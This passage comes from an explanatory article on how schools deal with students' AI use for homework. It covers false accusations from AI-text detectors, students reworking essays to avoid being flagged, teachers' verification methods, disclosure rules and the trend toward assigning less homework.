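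In this case the software may not have been at fault. NPR doesn't name the detector, but Edward Tian, a co-founder of GPTZero, says a score below 50% from his tool means the text was more likely written by a human. If the teacher's tool works the same way, its result was right and the teacher misread it. The school district says it doesn't pay for detectors and advises teachers not to rely on them.

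Other students describe similar experiences. In *AI Snags Innocent Student; Policy Needs Work*, Waldman (2025) describes spending two weeks on an essay about hate speech before her favourite teacher called her out of class and accused her of cheating. A student writing for the Los Angeles Times said that an essay contest disqualified her entry the day after she submitted it, because a detector had rated it 99% AI. The school newspaper The Vanguard reported that another student cried when her teacher showed her a "yellow" result for her history paper, which meant a mixture of human and AI writing. In Ohio, GPTZero flagged the work of a student whose first language is Mandarin. His teacher suggested that Grammarly was the cause, and the student says he used it only to clean up his writing.

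Such cases show how accusations happen and what consequences they have, but not how common false accusations are. In most of them, the only evidence of innocence is the student's word. Students who were rightly accused have little reason to write articles about it, and nobody writes about students whose AI essays went unnoticed. The Hingham case is just as unusual, because parents rarely sue over a grade such as a C-plus.

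The chance that an accused student is innocent also depends on the detector. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 100 essays and a detector catches them all. If it also flags 4% of the student-written essays, as Originality.ai did in Epoch's test, it will flag about three of the other 80, and roughly one accused student in seven will be innocent. With a detector as accurate as Pangram was in these tests, hardly any accused students would be innocent. But a teacher who treats a score of 31% as proof will accuse far more innocent students than either estimate suggests.

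### Effort spent on looking human

The Maryland student now runs every assignment through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites any sentence they flag as possibly AI-written. This adds about half an hour to each assignment, and she ends up changing sentences she wrote herself. A student quoted in a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima also rewrites and retests his essay until the detector gives it a low score.

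In half an hour, a student could do three of the ten-minute checks from the Rosalind Franklin essay example. A student who fears an accusation has a strong reason to use that time to reword her essay instead. She may lose a mark or two for a wrong date if the teacher notices it, but she could lose the whole grade over a high score from an AI detector. Rewording doesn't fix such errors, and it can make an honest writer's style blander and less her own.

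Students who do use AI have the same incentive. A history teacher in Los Angeles told the Wall Street Journal that students have AI write their essays and then use detectors to help humanise them. Humanising may introduce errors, but Karr and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning. According to Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era*, Grammarly offers staff a tool that analyses a document's version history, and offers students one that replaces phrases likely to set off a detector.

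Schools may add to the problem by teaching students the rules for using AI more than how to check its answers. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, three-quarters said their school or a teacher had told them when they could use AI for schoolwork, but only 51% had been told how to judge whether its answers are accurate (Prothero, 2026, *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*).

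### What teachers can still learn from homework

Teachers have good reason to be suspicious. John Singleton, an economist at the University of Rochester who worked on the ALEKS study, told Toppo that short homework essays no longer measure comprehension because he would get back 25 written by AI. This also affects honest students, because a good essay written at home is no longer strong evidence that its writer understood the material.

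Many teachers also have to deal with AI cheating alone. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) describes Paige Wyatt, a high school English teacher who spent her own money on detectors. Administrators had told her plenty about using AI to plan lessons but never how to catch cheating effectively. Some of her students copied from Google's AI summaries. At least 13 American states have passed laws on AI in education, but most direct agencies and districts to write their own guidance.

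Some schools pay for detectors. Broward County in Florida is spending more than $550,000 on a three-year contract with Turnitin, and its director of innovative learning told NPR that the tool is for starting conversations, not for grading. John Grady, who teaches English near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero and, if the score is above 50%, looks at how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If there were few edits, he asks the student about it. He estimates that about three-quarters of those who used AI admit it, and they have to rewrite the essay for less credit. Hingham followed much the same steps. These steps make a false accusation less likely, because an honest student can usually point to hours of drafting.

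But a revision history shows only how the words got into the document. A student can slowly retype a chatbot's essay so that it looks like her own work, and a student who wrote her draft on paper may look as if she pasted it. Neither a revision history nor an AI detector shows whether the student learned anything. An assistant professor of school psychology, writing in Fortune (2026), argues that schools should ask whether there is evidence of learning, as well as whether students used AI to cheat.

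### Homework in class, on the record or not at all

Teachers can most easily find out what students can do by watching them work. Denise Pope of Challenge Success advises teachers to have students start their homework in class, where ten minutes is enough to see who has finished and who is stuck. Al Rabanera, who teaches maths to struggling students in California, no longer sends home problems that students could paste into a chatbot. Instead, he uses poster projects and design challenges in class, and has students write their own word problems about things that interest them. A chatbot can write these problems too, so the exercise works best where he can ask students about them.

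Ashley Kannan, the history teacher in Illinois, now builds his writing assignments around one-to-one conferences. A student who has only reworded an essay will struggle to explain why she put her arguments in that order. But a teacher with 120 students who gave each a five-minute conference would need ten hours per assignment.

Other schools ask students to disclose how they used AI. Instructions from Hingham's English teachers required an appendix for every use, with the whole exchange, the tool, and how and why the student used it. Suggested reasons included procrastination and writer's block. Even a student who asked for one idea had to write the appendix, so disclosing AI use took longer than hiding it. The Laguna Beach school district in California tried a simpler method, a Google Docs add-on in which students state how much they used AI and for what. The district says its surveys suggest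 that students generally fill it in honestly. They may be less honest where admitting AI use lowers their marks.

Schools can also rely more on supervised exams, and AI companies can help to protect them. Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance and Tencent stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs during exam hours for the June 2025 Gaokao. Such restrictions apply only a few days a year, so students can still use the chatbots for the homework that prepares them for the exams.

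ASCD's *What If We Stopped Grading Homework?* (2026) argues for leaving homework out of grades, which would remove the grade incentive to copy. But students would also lose one reason to do the work. The Chinese records suggest that a distant exam is a weak substitute for that incentive, since most long-term AI users there outsourced their homework despite the entrance exams.

Many American schools are setting less homework. In an Education Week survey summarised by the education blogger Jacobs, only 33% reported no change and 3% an increase. Among those that had cut back, 47% said students refuse to do homework, 29% said cheating with AI had made it less valuable, and 28% said some students get more help at home than others. Education Week (2026) also mentions sports and other activities, which have grown since the pandemic and leave less time in the evening. Tom Loveless, who has long studied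 homework, told Toppo that teachers had been assigning less of it for at least a decade. He thinks AI could speed up this decline, or could lead teachers to set more homework if they expect AI to help students who are stuck.

Janine Bempechat, a former education professor at Boston University, warns that cutting homework may hurt the children schools most want to help. She would rather schools gave them time and help during the day or after school. Justin Reich of MIT accepts that some assignments are pointless, but says that "if we turn that spigot off, there's just going to be less learning". In the Chinese records, students who didn't use AI and spent longer on their homework did better in exams. Dropping homework because some students outsource it would take that practice away from those who still do it themselves.
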